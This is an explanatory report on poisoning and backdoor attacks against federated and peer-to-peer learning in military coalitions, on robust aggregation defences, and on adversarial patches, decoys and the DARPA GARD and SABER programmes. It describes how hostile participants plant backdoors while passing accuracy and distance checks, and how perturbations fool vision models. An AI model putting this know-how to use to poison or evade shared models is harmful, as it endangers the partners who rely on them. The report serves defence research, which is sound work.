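Federated learning is designed to hide participants' data, so it also hides bad data. An analyst could listen to a few pooled recordings and notice that someone had labelled drones as motorcycles, but allies who use federated learning exchange only model updates, each a list of a million small numbers. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, pointed out that the server cannot see the participants' data or how they trained, and tested what a single dishonest participant could do as a result. Bhagoji did the work at IBM. A year later Chakraborty, Alzantot and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Poisoning Attacks In Coalition Systems Under Incomplete Model Information*, presented this line of research to DAIS ITA as a coalition problem.

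### Faulty, captured and hostile partners

A bad update may come from an honest partner with a damaged microphone or careless labels, from a loyal partner's device that the enemy has captured or hacked, or from an insider, such as a bribed technician or a member government with its own reasons for spoiling the model. The coalition would want to repair the microphone, cut off the captured device and confront the insider, but it cannot tell from the numbers in an update which problem it has. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that deliberate sabotage looks the same to a detector as an ordinary system failure.

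An attacker's power depends mostly on what they control. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for example by adding false labels, and the device's software still computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the device and can send any update they choose. Data poisoning is easier but weaker, because the update is always one that training could have produced.

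Attackers also differ in what they want. General sabotage makes the model worse at everything. A backdoor makes it wrong on chosen inputs, such as one type of drone, without affecting its performance on others. Some researchers use "backdoor" only where a particular feature or pattern triggers the error, and call other cases targeted poisoning. An ordinary accuracy test will miss a backdoor unless it includes the chosen input. Sabotage is easier to detect, but developers can still miss it. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that if a model reaches 80 per cent accuracy when it could have reached 85, developers with nothing to compare it with may assume 80 is the best available.

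### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose ten participants are adjusting one weight, and the server averages their updates equally. Nine honest participants send +1, and the tenth sends −100. The average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so the weight falls even though nine of the ten wanted to raise it. If the server first shrinks any update larger than 1 to a size of 1, the average is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The hostile participant can now contribute at most a tenth of the largest possible step.

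This defence is called clipping. For a whole model, an update's size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its changes. If the size exceeds a limit L, the server multiplies the update by L divided by that size.

Federated averaging weights participants by how much data they have, but the server cannot check the amounts they report. In the earlier example with 600 British, 300 American and 100 Kish recordings, Kish could claim 9,100 and receive 91 per cent of the weighting. A cap on the number of examples counted for each participant would prevent this. If all the figures are honest, anyone who breaks into the British node still controls 60 per cent of the weighting, even with clipping.

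Other defences replace the average. Suppose four honest participants send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for a weight, and a hostile fifth participant sends 50. The average of the honest values is 1.1.

| Rule | What the server does | Result | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds up and divides by five | 10.88 | No participant sends extreme values |
| Clipping, limit 1.5 | Shrinks large updates, then averages | 1.18 | Small pushes do little harm |
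| Median | Takes the middle value of each weight | 1.1 | Most participants are honest and roughly agree |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.2 | Hostile values are the extreme ones |
| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | Honest updates lie close together |

Krum is a distance-based rule. With n participants, of whom f may be hostile, the server adds up the distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. Here it uses two neighbours and keeps the value 1.0, whose total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the hostile value's total is over 97. The server has to estimate f in advance. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants, so it needs five to protect against one attacker.

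Many coalitions are smaller than that. In one scenario from Verma and colleagues, Britain, the United States and Kish train together through a server in the United States. Three partners are too few for Krum. A median of three can withstand one hostile partner, but for each weight it keeps one partner's number and ignores the other two. Clipping works with any number of participants, but one of three equal partners still has a third of the influence. Counting devices instead of nations would raise the number of participants, but an enemy inside one nation's network might then control dozens of them.

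### One hostile participant in ten

Bhagoji and colleagues mainly used 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and repeated the basic attack with census data. Ten participants trained a neural network together. The hostile one wanted the joint model to label a particular sandal as a sneaker. It could not see the others' current updates. All ten held similar data, which should have made an unusual update easy to spot.

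In the simplest attack, the attacker trained towards the wrong label and enlarged the resulting update to make up for the averaging. After three rounds, the joint model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify the other pictures well. False labels without an enlarged update did not work in the tests, even when the attacker had about as many mislabelled pictures as each participant had training data.

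They measured stealth with two checks that a server could run, although standard federated learning includes neither:

- **Accuracy.** The server adds one participant's update to the current model and tests the result on data it has kept back. If the result is much less accurate than a model built from everyone else's updates, the server flags the participant.
- **Distance.** The server measures how far each update lies from all the others, and flags a participant whose range of distances is unlike the rest.

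Both checks could catch the simplest attack. A second version, designed to do harm while looking normal, passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds when the check allowed a tolerance of ten percentage points. A third, which alternated between the two aims, escaped detection in almost every round, and its distances overlapped with those of honest participants. The accuracy check also requires the server to hold suitable test data, which partners who refuse to share recordings may not supply.

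The robust rules of the time did badly. Krum selected the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds, and since it discards all the others, the attacker alone determined the change to the model in those rounds. With the median, the model gave the wrong label with a confidence of almost 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the attacker did not need to enlarge its update. Researchers had designed both rules against an opponent who wants training to fail, but this attacker wanted the model to train successfully and mislabel only one sandal.

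Bhagoji and colleagues also compared visual explanations, which highlight the parts of a picture that led to a model's decision. The explanations from the honest and poisoned models were almost indistinguishable. DAIS ITA had hoped that explanations would help users decide how far to trust a model, but these would have given a user no reason for suspicion.

The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but not how often one would work in practice. Changing the label of one picture is also much easier than hiding every drone of a certain type from every angle.

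### Clipping with sparsification

Three members of the same team later worked on a defence, *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), which combines clipping with sparsification, the method described earlier of keeping only the largest changes. Devices clip their updates, and the server sparsifies the average, changing only the k weights with the largest accumulated totals. A hostile update in an unusual direction needs large values to get into the top k, but clipping keeps its values small.

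The simulations had 100,000 devices, of which 100 took part in each round. On average, two of those 100 were hostile, and the hostile devices cooperated by sending identical updates. The fourth task, handwritten characters, had 35,000 devices, of which 35 took part in each round. The table gives the share of the attacker's chosen examples that the final model got wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

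| Defence | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Clothing | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Clipping alone failed completely, although it limits the size of each update. In the example with ten participants, a shift of 0.1 per round adds up to 5 over fifty rounds unless other updates counteract it. Honest participants counteract general sabotage because the model gets worse on their own data, but they may have no examples of the input chosen for a backdoor, and so no reason to correct the model's response to it.

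Early changes also affect everything the model learns afterwards. Panda and colleagues put a limit on how far a poisoned model can end up from a clean one:

distance ≤ Λ·(1 + dc)^Λ·ρ

Λ is the sum of the step sizes over training, d is the number of weights, and c measures how strongly a change in the model alters the next update. The attacker can add at most ρ per round, where ρ is the clipping limit L times the hostile share of participants. Sparsification replaces d with 2k and the last factor with ρ + 2γ, where γ accounts for what the server leaves out. For a model with 7 million weights and k = 1,000, the number that multiplies c falls from 7 million to 2,000.

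The guarantee is still very weak. With Λ = 1 and c = 0.25, which Panda and colleagues derived for a very simple network, it allows the attacker's push to grow about 500-fold. They acknowledge that this limit may be loose. The experiments are better evidence, because their defence kept poisoned models less than half as far from clean ones as the next-best defence did.

SparseFed may lower accuracy by more than the one percentage point that the SparseFed paper gives as the maximum. In the paper's own comparison without attackers, accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent with k = 50,000, and to just under 80 per cent with k = 1,000, the value the paper reports using for three of the four tasks in the table.

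The server sparsifies only after averaging, so every device must still upload its full update. Panda and colleagues obtained similar protection with a variant that compresses the uploads. DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* places the research at step three of the nine-step maturity scale and suggests combining the defence with secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the sum of the updates.

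Most robust rules are difficult to apply when the server sees only the sum of the updates, because it cannot pick out a suspicious one. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that these rules generally need access to individual updates, which can leak information about the data behind them. SparseFed can pick the top k from the sum alone, but someone still has to check that a hostile device has clipped its own update.

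### Honest partners who look hostile

The fifth participant in the five-value example could instead be an honest Kish listening post that sends a much larger update than the others, 6, because it alone has recorded a new type of drone. Clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give the same results for 6 as they did for 50. Only the plain average changes, to 2.08. Coalition members want partners who observe things they do not, but the more unusual a partner's data are, the more its updates resemble an attack.

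The accuracy lost to robust aggregation depends on how much the data differ between participants. Panda and colleagues gave each device examples of only one class. Even with no attacker, the model reached only 10 per cent accuracy with either Krum or the median, compared with 90 per cent with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues used a less extreme mix across 1,000 participants. Krum still reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 46.9 per cent, but the median reduced it by only 2.4 percentage points and the trimmed mean did not reduce it.

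Some newer methods give the server a reference for what honest updates look like. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few participants known to be honest. The server reduces all the updates to two dimensions, groups those that lie close together, and uses the known honest ones to identify the honest group. It then tries to recover honest updates that lie just outside that group. The method relies on honest updates being closer to each other than to hostile ones, which may not be true of the Kish listening post.

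It also requires at least two participants known to be honest. These may make up no more than half of all honest participants, so there must be at least four honest participants. In a coalition, someone would have to decide which nations count as known to be honest, and those nations' data would then define what is normal. Other methods use a small, clean data set on the server as the reference, but a drone missing from that data set would raise the same difficulty.

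Coalition members take part in every round, so the server can build up a record of each member's behaviour. This is an advantage over the setting that Panda and colleagues studied, where each phone takes part only once. However, Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who send honest updates in some rounds to earn trust and hostile ones in others.

### Realistic limits on the attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated the danger of corrupted contributions. Those who designed the leading attacks had assumed control of up to 25 per cent of participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into them, hide from security software and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar's team considered 0.1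 per cent a realistic maximum for attackers who can only alter data, and 0.01 per cent for those who control the devices.

Within these limits, general sabotage usually did little. The server picks only a small share of the phones each round, so most rounds include no attacker. On a task with small colour photographs, plain averaging reached 86.6 per cent accuracy without an attack, 85.1 per cent under data poisoning and 82.9 per cent under model poisoning. The accuracy of a model trained on shopping records fell further, from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent under model poisoning. With robust rules, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and clipping did as well as more complicated methods.

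A small coalition does not have that protection. In a coalition of ten, one hostile member is 10 per cent of the participants, a thousand times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for controlled devices, and all ten members would normally take part in every round. They found that with plain averaging, the model stops learning as soon as the server picks a single participant that sends hostile updates. Their data poisoning against clipping had little effect at realistic shares of hostile participants, but it became effective at around 10 per cent.

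They also considered groups of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, which are closer to a coalition. They dismissed model poisoning there as impractical because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to remain inside a member's systems for a long time. They therefore tested only false data from customers, using 50 organisations, and found no effect even on plain averaging.

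Part of this argument applies to a coalition. Allies know who their members are, so an enemy cannot easily join under many false names, and the allies can withdraw a device's credentials once they know it is lost. But professional maintenance does not protect a radio that the enemy takes from an ambushed patrol. A hostile state is also more patient than a criminal and does not need the attack to make money.

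The study also leaves out backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that false labels can plant a backdoor even in systems with the best defences of the time, although they had almost no effect when used for general sabotage. Shejwalkar's team found clipping sufficient and Panda and colleagues found it useless, largely because the first team tested general sabotage with very few attackers, while Panda's team tested targeted errors with 2 per cent of devices hostile. A coalition has more reason to worry about Panda's result, because an enemy who can plant a backdoor would probably prefer a model that works until the day of the attack.

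Attackers have also learned to work around specific defences. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes methods that adjust a hostile update until it passes the rule in use, sometimes with only small changes to each weight. If the hostile fifth participant in the earlier example sent 1.4 instead of 50, none of the rules in the table would treat it as unusual. Its effect in that round would be small, so the attacker would have to rely on many rounds or many weights.

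### Poisoning without a central server

In peer-to-peer learning, no single server can screen the updates, so each node has to assess its neighbours itself. Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019) studied this problem for military coalitions in *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, running model-poisoning attacks on networks with no central node to combine the updates. They summarised the work for DAIS ITA that September in *Investigating the robustness of peer-to-peer machine learning*.

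An attacker's influence changes when there is no server. A server that averages the models of 20 participants equally gives each a weight of one twentieth. A radio that can reach only two others, and averages their models with its own, gives each neighbour's model a weight of one third. Three models are also too few to use Krum.

In peer-to-peer learning, a node's influence weakens with distance. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, give the example of a chain of five nodes, where repeated averaging reduces an update from one end to 1/54 of its original strength by the time it reaches the other. But they also found that an attacker controlling one node could steer the models of its immediate neighbours at will.

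The attacker's position therefore matters a great deal. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), Syros, Yar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on poisoning in peer-to-peer networks, although Tomsett and colleagues had presented theirs four years before. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in simulated networks, typically of 60 nodes. According to Northeastern University's summary of the paper, an attacker who controlled 5 per cent of the nodes, or three out of 60, could get the label they wanted for 42 per cent of inputs with the trigger pattern. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by no more than two percentage points.

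The most vulnerable networks had a few hubs with many connections, because an attacker who controls the hubs can reach almost every other node. The attacker needed to see only about a fifth of the nodes. The attack was stronger when the attacker also made some honest nodes fail, so that their updates went missing. In a tactical network, the hubs would be relays and command vehicles, and jamming could cut off the honest nodes.

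Syros and colleagues defended the network by having each node clip its neighbours' updates more tightly than its own. They report that this stopped the backdoors without lowering accuracy. The defence gives each node's own data more influence, which helps only if the enemy has not corrupted that data.

The Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse contributed to *DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of attackers who cooperate. It assumes that the enemy controls several nodes and knows nothing about the models on the others. The attackers compare the models on their own nodes to choose the direction that does the most damage. This attack was consistently more effective than earlier ones on three image tasks and three network layouts. The participants all had similar data, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would work in a coalition whose partners have different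 data.

Several teams have proposed defences for these networks:

- Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, let nodes rate one another's trustworthiness by how much their updates vary, and add a mechanism for recovering from damage. In simulations, this kept accuracy high against groups of cooperating attackers.
- In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each node fetches models from a small random selection of other nodes instead of from everyone. This cuts the number of messages and still protects the training with high probability. On a tactical radio network, though, a randomly chosen node may be several links away, so the saving may be smaller.

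A hostile node can abuse a defence by falsely accusing honest nodes. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) addresses this problem for hospitals that train a model together. Each participant commits to its update before revealing it, and a small committee of peers then compares the update's size and direction with those of updates they already hold. The committee members publish the figures behind their votes, so anyone can repeat the calculation and expose a false accusation.

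Abed and colleagues also permanently exclude participants that provably break the rules, but only temporarily suspend those whose updates look odd. They reason that permanently removing an honest hospital would also lose its data for the model. This approach suits a coalition, where wrongly expelling an ally would also do political damage.

On medical images, when participants' data differed, the method identified hostile participants with about twice the precision of the best existing system (precision is the share of accusations that are correct). It also halved the time needed for checking. But it needs a shared ledger that members can read and add to throughout training, which is hard to maintain when a network splits in two.

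### When plain averaging does better

Robust rules can be less accurate than a weighted average. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied label poisoning, in which some nodes have false labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. In one experiment, ten nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits, and each had examples of only one digit. One node had reversed its labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. The researchers compared a weighted average with five robust rules on two network layouts. The average remained accurate on both, but on one layout the accuracy of all five robust rules dropped sharply, to below that of the average.

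This is because each node combines only its own model and those of its neighbours. Even if only a tenth of the nodes in the network are poisoned, a third of the models that a node combines can be poisoned if it has just two neighbours. If δ is the largest poisoned share that any node combines, the error factor for the trimmed mean grows roughly as δ/(1 − 2δ). It is 0.125 when δ is a tenth and 1 when δ is a third, and the guarantee disappears when δ reaches one half. For two of the other rules, the formula is δ/(1 − 3δ), so the guarantee disappears at one third.

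The averaging weights give every node the same total influence on the network, so a poisoned node in a group of ten has a tenth of the influence, whatever its position. The damage is also limited because false labels still produce updates of roughly normal size.

Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can do better when the nodes' data differ strongly and one of three conditions holds. The first is that poisoned nodes are more common among some node's neighbours than in the network as a whole. The second is that the honest nodes have few links to one another and many poisoned neighbours. The third is that the honest nodes are connected only through a poisoned one. In the town, this third condition would hold if the patrol that links the market to the bridge had mislabelled its recordings. A rule that rejects the patrol's models would then also cut the two honest groups off from each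 other. With plain averaging, each group would still receive what the other has learned, along with some of the patrol's mistakes.

This result is useful for a coalition worried mainly about honest partners who mislabel data, because robust rules could then do more harm than good. It does not apply to captured devices that send arbitrary numbers, since one such device can ruin a plain average in a single round. Peng and colleagues also studied only general sabotage, not backdoors. A coalition has to choose its rule before training begins, before it knows whether it will face careless labelling or an enemy who has captured one of its radios.

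## Deceiving a trained model through its sensors

An enemy who cannot tamper with a coalition's training can still control what its sensors record. In the town, the enemy might repaint a van, park a plywood copy of one at the market, or set off fireworks near the American microphones. This is input deception, called evasion in the technical literature. It works against shared models and also against a model that one nation trained alone on untampered data.

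Dummies, smoke, paint and nets have long been used to deceive sensors. Since about 2013, researchers have also developed patterns computed specifically to mislead a model, which a person might not notice or might take for decoration.

### How small changes add up

A model receives a picture as a list of brightness values. Suppose a simple model takes 10,000 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "van" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one picture of a van is 1.

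Changing every value by 0.02, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.02, because most of the effects cancel out. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose each change so that it lowers the score. Together the changes lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, from 1 to −1, and the model no longer reports a van. A person would hardly notice the difference, because each point in the picture has changed by only a fiftieth of the full range.

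Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to a single picture they often respond in much the same way. The attacker's task is usually written as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The attacker adds the disturbance δ, and ε is the most that any one value may change (0.02 in the example). Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, while the attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "ambulance", lowers the loss for that label instead.

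*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work published by the US standards agency NIST, traces early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that altered inputs could fool spam filters, and in 2013 two teams independently found an effective method that also worked on neural networks. Researchers have also attacked speech software by making a recording that is very similar to an existing one but is transcribed as any text they choose.

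Models on small devices may be easier to fool. Engineers often store the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory and power. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this loss of precision amplifies errors and makes a model less robust to attack.

### From a stored picture to a painted van

An attacker can set every pixel value in a stored picture exactly, but controls only the paint on a real van. The printer or paint shop cannot reproduce every colour, the light changes during the day, and the camera adds its own blur and compression.

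Distance alone can remove a fine pattern from an image. Suppose a drone's camera takes images 4,000 pixels wide, which cover 100 metres of ground from a height of 100 metres. A one-metre panel on a roof then spans 40 pixels. From 1,000 metres, the same panel spans 4 pixels, too few to show most of the pattern.

Attackers therefore drop the requirement that the change be invisible and use a conspicuous patch, which covers a small area but can have any colours. They also design it for many viewing conditions at once:

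maximise the average, over conditions t, of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Each t is one combination of conditions such as angle, distance and light. A pattern that works well on average can still fail at the angle from which the drone arrives.

In a much-cited test, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The model gave this wrong label in all their laboratory pictures and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. DARPA (2019), the US defence research agency, used the example to explain the danger.

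At 25 frames per second, that still leaves about four correct frames every second. Software would catch the sign if it raises an alert after a single correct frame, but not if it goes by the majority. The researchers had also cropped the frames to the sign, so their model only had to name it, whereas a detector on a drone also has to find the object. Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack because the pattern has to work in many overlapping boxes of different sizes.

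Few researchers have tested printed patches against aerial detectors outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers designed patches on a computer, printed them and photographed them from the air in real surroundings to see how much of their effect remained. Simulating different weather during the design did not necessarily make the patches more effective, so we should not assume that attackers can overcome physical conditions just by simulating more of them. This may be because a pattern that has to work in both fog and sunshine is a compromise between the two.

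### What the attacker knows

How precisely an enemy can design such a pattern depends on what they know about the model.

| Attacker's knowledge | How an enemy might get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model ("white-box") | Copying it from a captured device, or bribing an insider | Calculating the most damaging change directly |
| Only its answers ("black-box") | Capturing a working device whose contents are locked | Searching by trial and error |
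| Neither | – | Building a similar model and hoping that a pattern made for it also works on the real one |

The last approach works more often than one might expect, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Many cases fall in between, and researchers call these "grey-box". For example, an enemy might know which public model the coalition started from but not how the coalition trained it further.

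Sharing a model makes the first case more likely. Suppose 200 devices carry the same model and each has a 1 per cent chance of being captured in a given month. The chance that the enemy captures at least one that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Locking the device's memory would help, but the enemy could still feed pictures to the device and read its outputs.

DAIS ITA studied how many such attempts, or queries, an attacker needs. Earlier methods used the model's answers to estimate how the loss changes with each input value, which takes a great many queries for a picture with 150,000 values. The programme's GenAttack instead uses a form of artificial evolution, repeatedly keeping and recombining the altered inputs that come closest to producing the wrong answer. It needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, one of the first methods for attacking a model through its answers alone.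 The programme also attacked models for text and sound.

ZOO was a very early method, so the factor of 237 is a poor guide to how GenAttack compares with current ones. The number of queries needed has continued to fall, and Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. A captured device that processes ten pictures a second could process that many in under two minutes. Attacking a drone overhead this way would be much harder, because for each query the enemy would have to show it a new pattern and guess the model's output from how the drone flew.

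DAIS ITA also found that explanations can help an attacker. The parts of a picture that an explanation highlights are close to what the attacker would otherwise have to work out through many queries, so the team used them to build attacks that need fewer queries. As a defence, they proposed differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to the explanations. They report that this provably limits the attacker's advantage while keeping the explanations faithful to the model.

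Coalition officers who rely on another nation's model need explanations more than its builders do, but sharing the explanations more widely makes them more likely to leak. Both lines of work had reached about step three of the nine-step maturity scale when the programme ended.

### The NIST classification

NIST's current classification, from March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes three attacker goals for models that classify or predict.

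| Goal | Examples | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system unavailable | Poisoning that ruins the whole model; inputs that use up time and energy | Training data or the model; for the energy attack, only the ability to send inputs |
| Make it give wrong answers | Input deception; backdoors | The input; for backdoors, usually the training data as well |
| Extract secrets | Copying the model; recovering its training data | The ability to send inputs |

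Attacks on energy use have received little attention in military research, although they could matter a good deal at the tactical edge. An input that keeps a processor busy for longer drains the battery, which may disable a small sensor even if all its answers are correct.

Decoys fit less well under evasion, which the classification defines as altering an input so that it stays similar to the original but gets a different answer from the model. A plywood van is not an altered version of another input. However, the same document lists masks and wigs among its real cases of evasion, so in practice the category also includes ordinary disguise.

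### Decoys and disguise in use

In August 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine was building wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones found the copies and passed on their positions, and a senior Ukrainian official said they had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks for NATO pilots to bomb. *Newsweek* reported the following year that a US Air Force survey had found 14 destroyed tanks, against an original claim of about 120. NATO's revised figure was 93. Dummies accounted for only part of the difference, since pilots can also misjudge or double-count hits on real tanks.

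In both wars it was mainly people who misjudged what they saw. There is less public evidence of older methods defeating machine vision in combat. Satellite pictures from 2023 show Russian bombers parked with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make a plane hard for many computer vision models to recognise, but she did not say whether this had saved any aircraft.

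Such a trick can take little effort. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have spotted the moving box, but the system had only learned what walking people look like.

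### Which a commander has more reason to fear

Older methods, such as dummy launchers, have a better record than computed attacks. They have drawn expensive missiles in war, while DARPA's programme page *SABER* states that computed attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". They also require no knowledge of the model. A dummy launcher mostly keeps working after the coalition updates its software, but a computed pattern may not.

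Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages from their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing patterns to mislead the system. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of which used masks, or photographs or videos of other people.

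The web-page study would have missed a good computed attack, though, because it covered only pages about which the system was uncertain, and such an attack makes a model confident in the wrong answer. Military successes would also be hard to find, because an army that had hidden its vehicles this way would be unlikely to announce it.

The best reason to fear computed patterns is that they can be copied. A convincing dummy takes time and materials to build, and draws fire to only one place. A pattern that fools the coalition's shared model could be put on hundreds of vehicles, and could work against every device running that model until the coalition replaces the model. Sending out a replacement may take a long time over weak links.

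People provide some protection against computed patterns if they see the picture, because a tank with a strange panel on its roof still looks like a tank to an officer. But at the tactical edge, a camera often sends only a short alert instead of the picture, and it sends nothing if the model finds nothing. A dummy does trigger an alert, and the officer who receives it may be fooled too.

On present evidence, a commander has more reason to fear the older methods than computed patterns. The older methods have worked in war, and any enemy can use them against both the software and the people who check it. Computed patterns would become the greater concern if the enemy obtained the coalition's model and showed that the patterns work outdoors at realistic distances. The enemy can also combine the two approaches, for instance by printing a computed pattern on an ordinary camouflage net.

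### GARD, TORVICE and SABER

The US government's main research effort on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019. Most defences at the time worked only against the particular attack they were designed for. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and more realistic ways of testing them.

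Its published results are mainly tools for researchers:

- **Armory** is a platform for testing defences against known attacks. DARPA (2021) explains that researchers can alter the scenarios to check whether a defence holds up across a range of attacks.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** is a software library for attacking and defending models. It began outside the programme, and GARD's researchers developed it further.
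- **APRICOT** is a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, for testing object detectors.
- **A self-study collection from Google** contains deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise.

In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A year later, however, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that widely used machine-learning algorithms still had no security proofs like those that exist for some cryptographic algorithms.

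Australia, Britain and the United States tested complete vehicles in South Australia in late 2023 under their AUKUS security partnership. They called the trial Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE). American and British robotic ground vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route while Australian scientists attacked them. *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), lists electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation among the attacks. The vehicles stood in for mobile rocket launchers as well as smaller machines, but carried no weapons, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

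Neither account mentions computed patterns. A laser that dazzles a camera is more like smoke, because it deprives the model of a usable picture whatever its weights are. The trial shows that three allies can run such a test together. Both governments presented it as a success, but they did not publish how many missions the vehicles completed under attack, or how many they would have completed without it, so outsiders cannot judge how well the vehicles withstood the attacks.

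DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with attacks under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model. SABER is to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in the field.

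The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, or the data before it reaches the model.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the test rules. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team's level of knowledge varies from complete access to what DARPA calls "hidden-box". The team must consider the effects on several sensors, such as the ordinary and thermal cameras on a drone. DARPA measures success partly by whether the attack worsens the decisions of the person supervising the machine, a measure that most laboratory studies leave out.

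Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. Participants need a security clearance for the exercises and DARPA's approval to publish.

SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for ground vehicles and another nine for drones. If work started in February 2026, the ground tests would run until early 2027 and the drone tests until late 2027. DARPA had not published any results by December 2026.

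### Training on altered inputs

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For each training example, a program searches for the most damaging change within the limit ε, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example with its correct label:

choose weights to minimise the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

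If the search takes ten steps, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs as fast as usual, so a coalition can train it at home and send it to small devices. Retraining it in the field would be much harder.

Madry and colleagues, who developed the modern version of adversarial training in 2017, tested it on small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, too small for most people to notice. An ordinary model was right 95.2 per cent of the time on clean pictures but only 3.5 per cent under attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87.3 per cent and raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy under attack to only about 74 per cent, even with a much larger model and more data.

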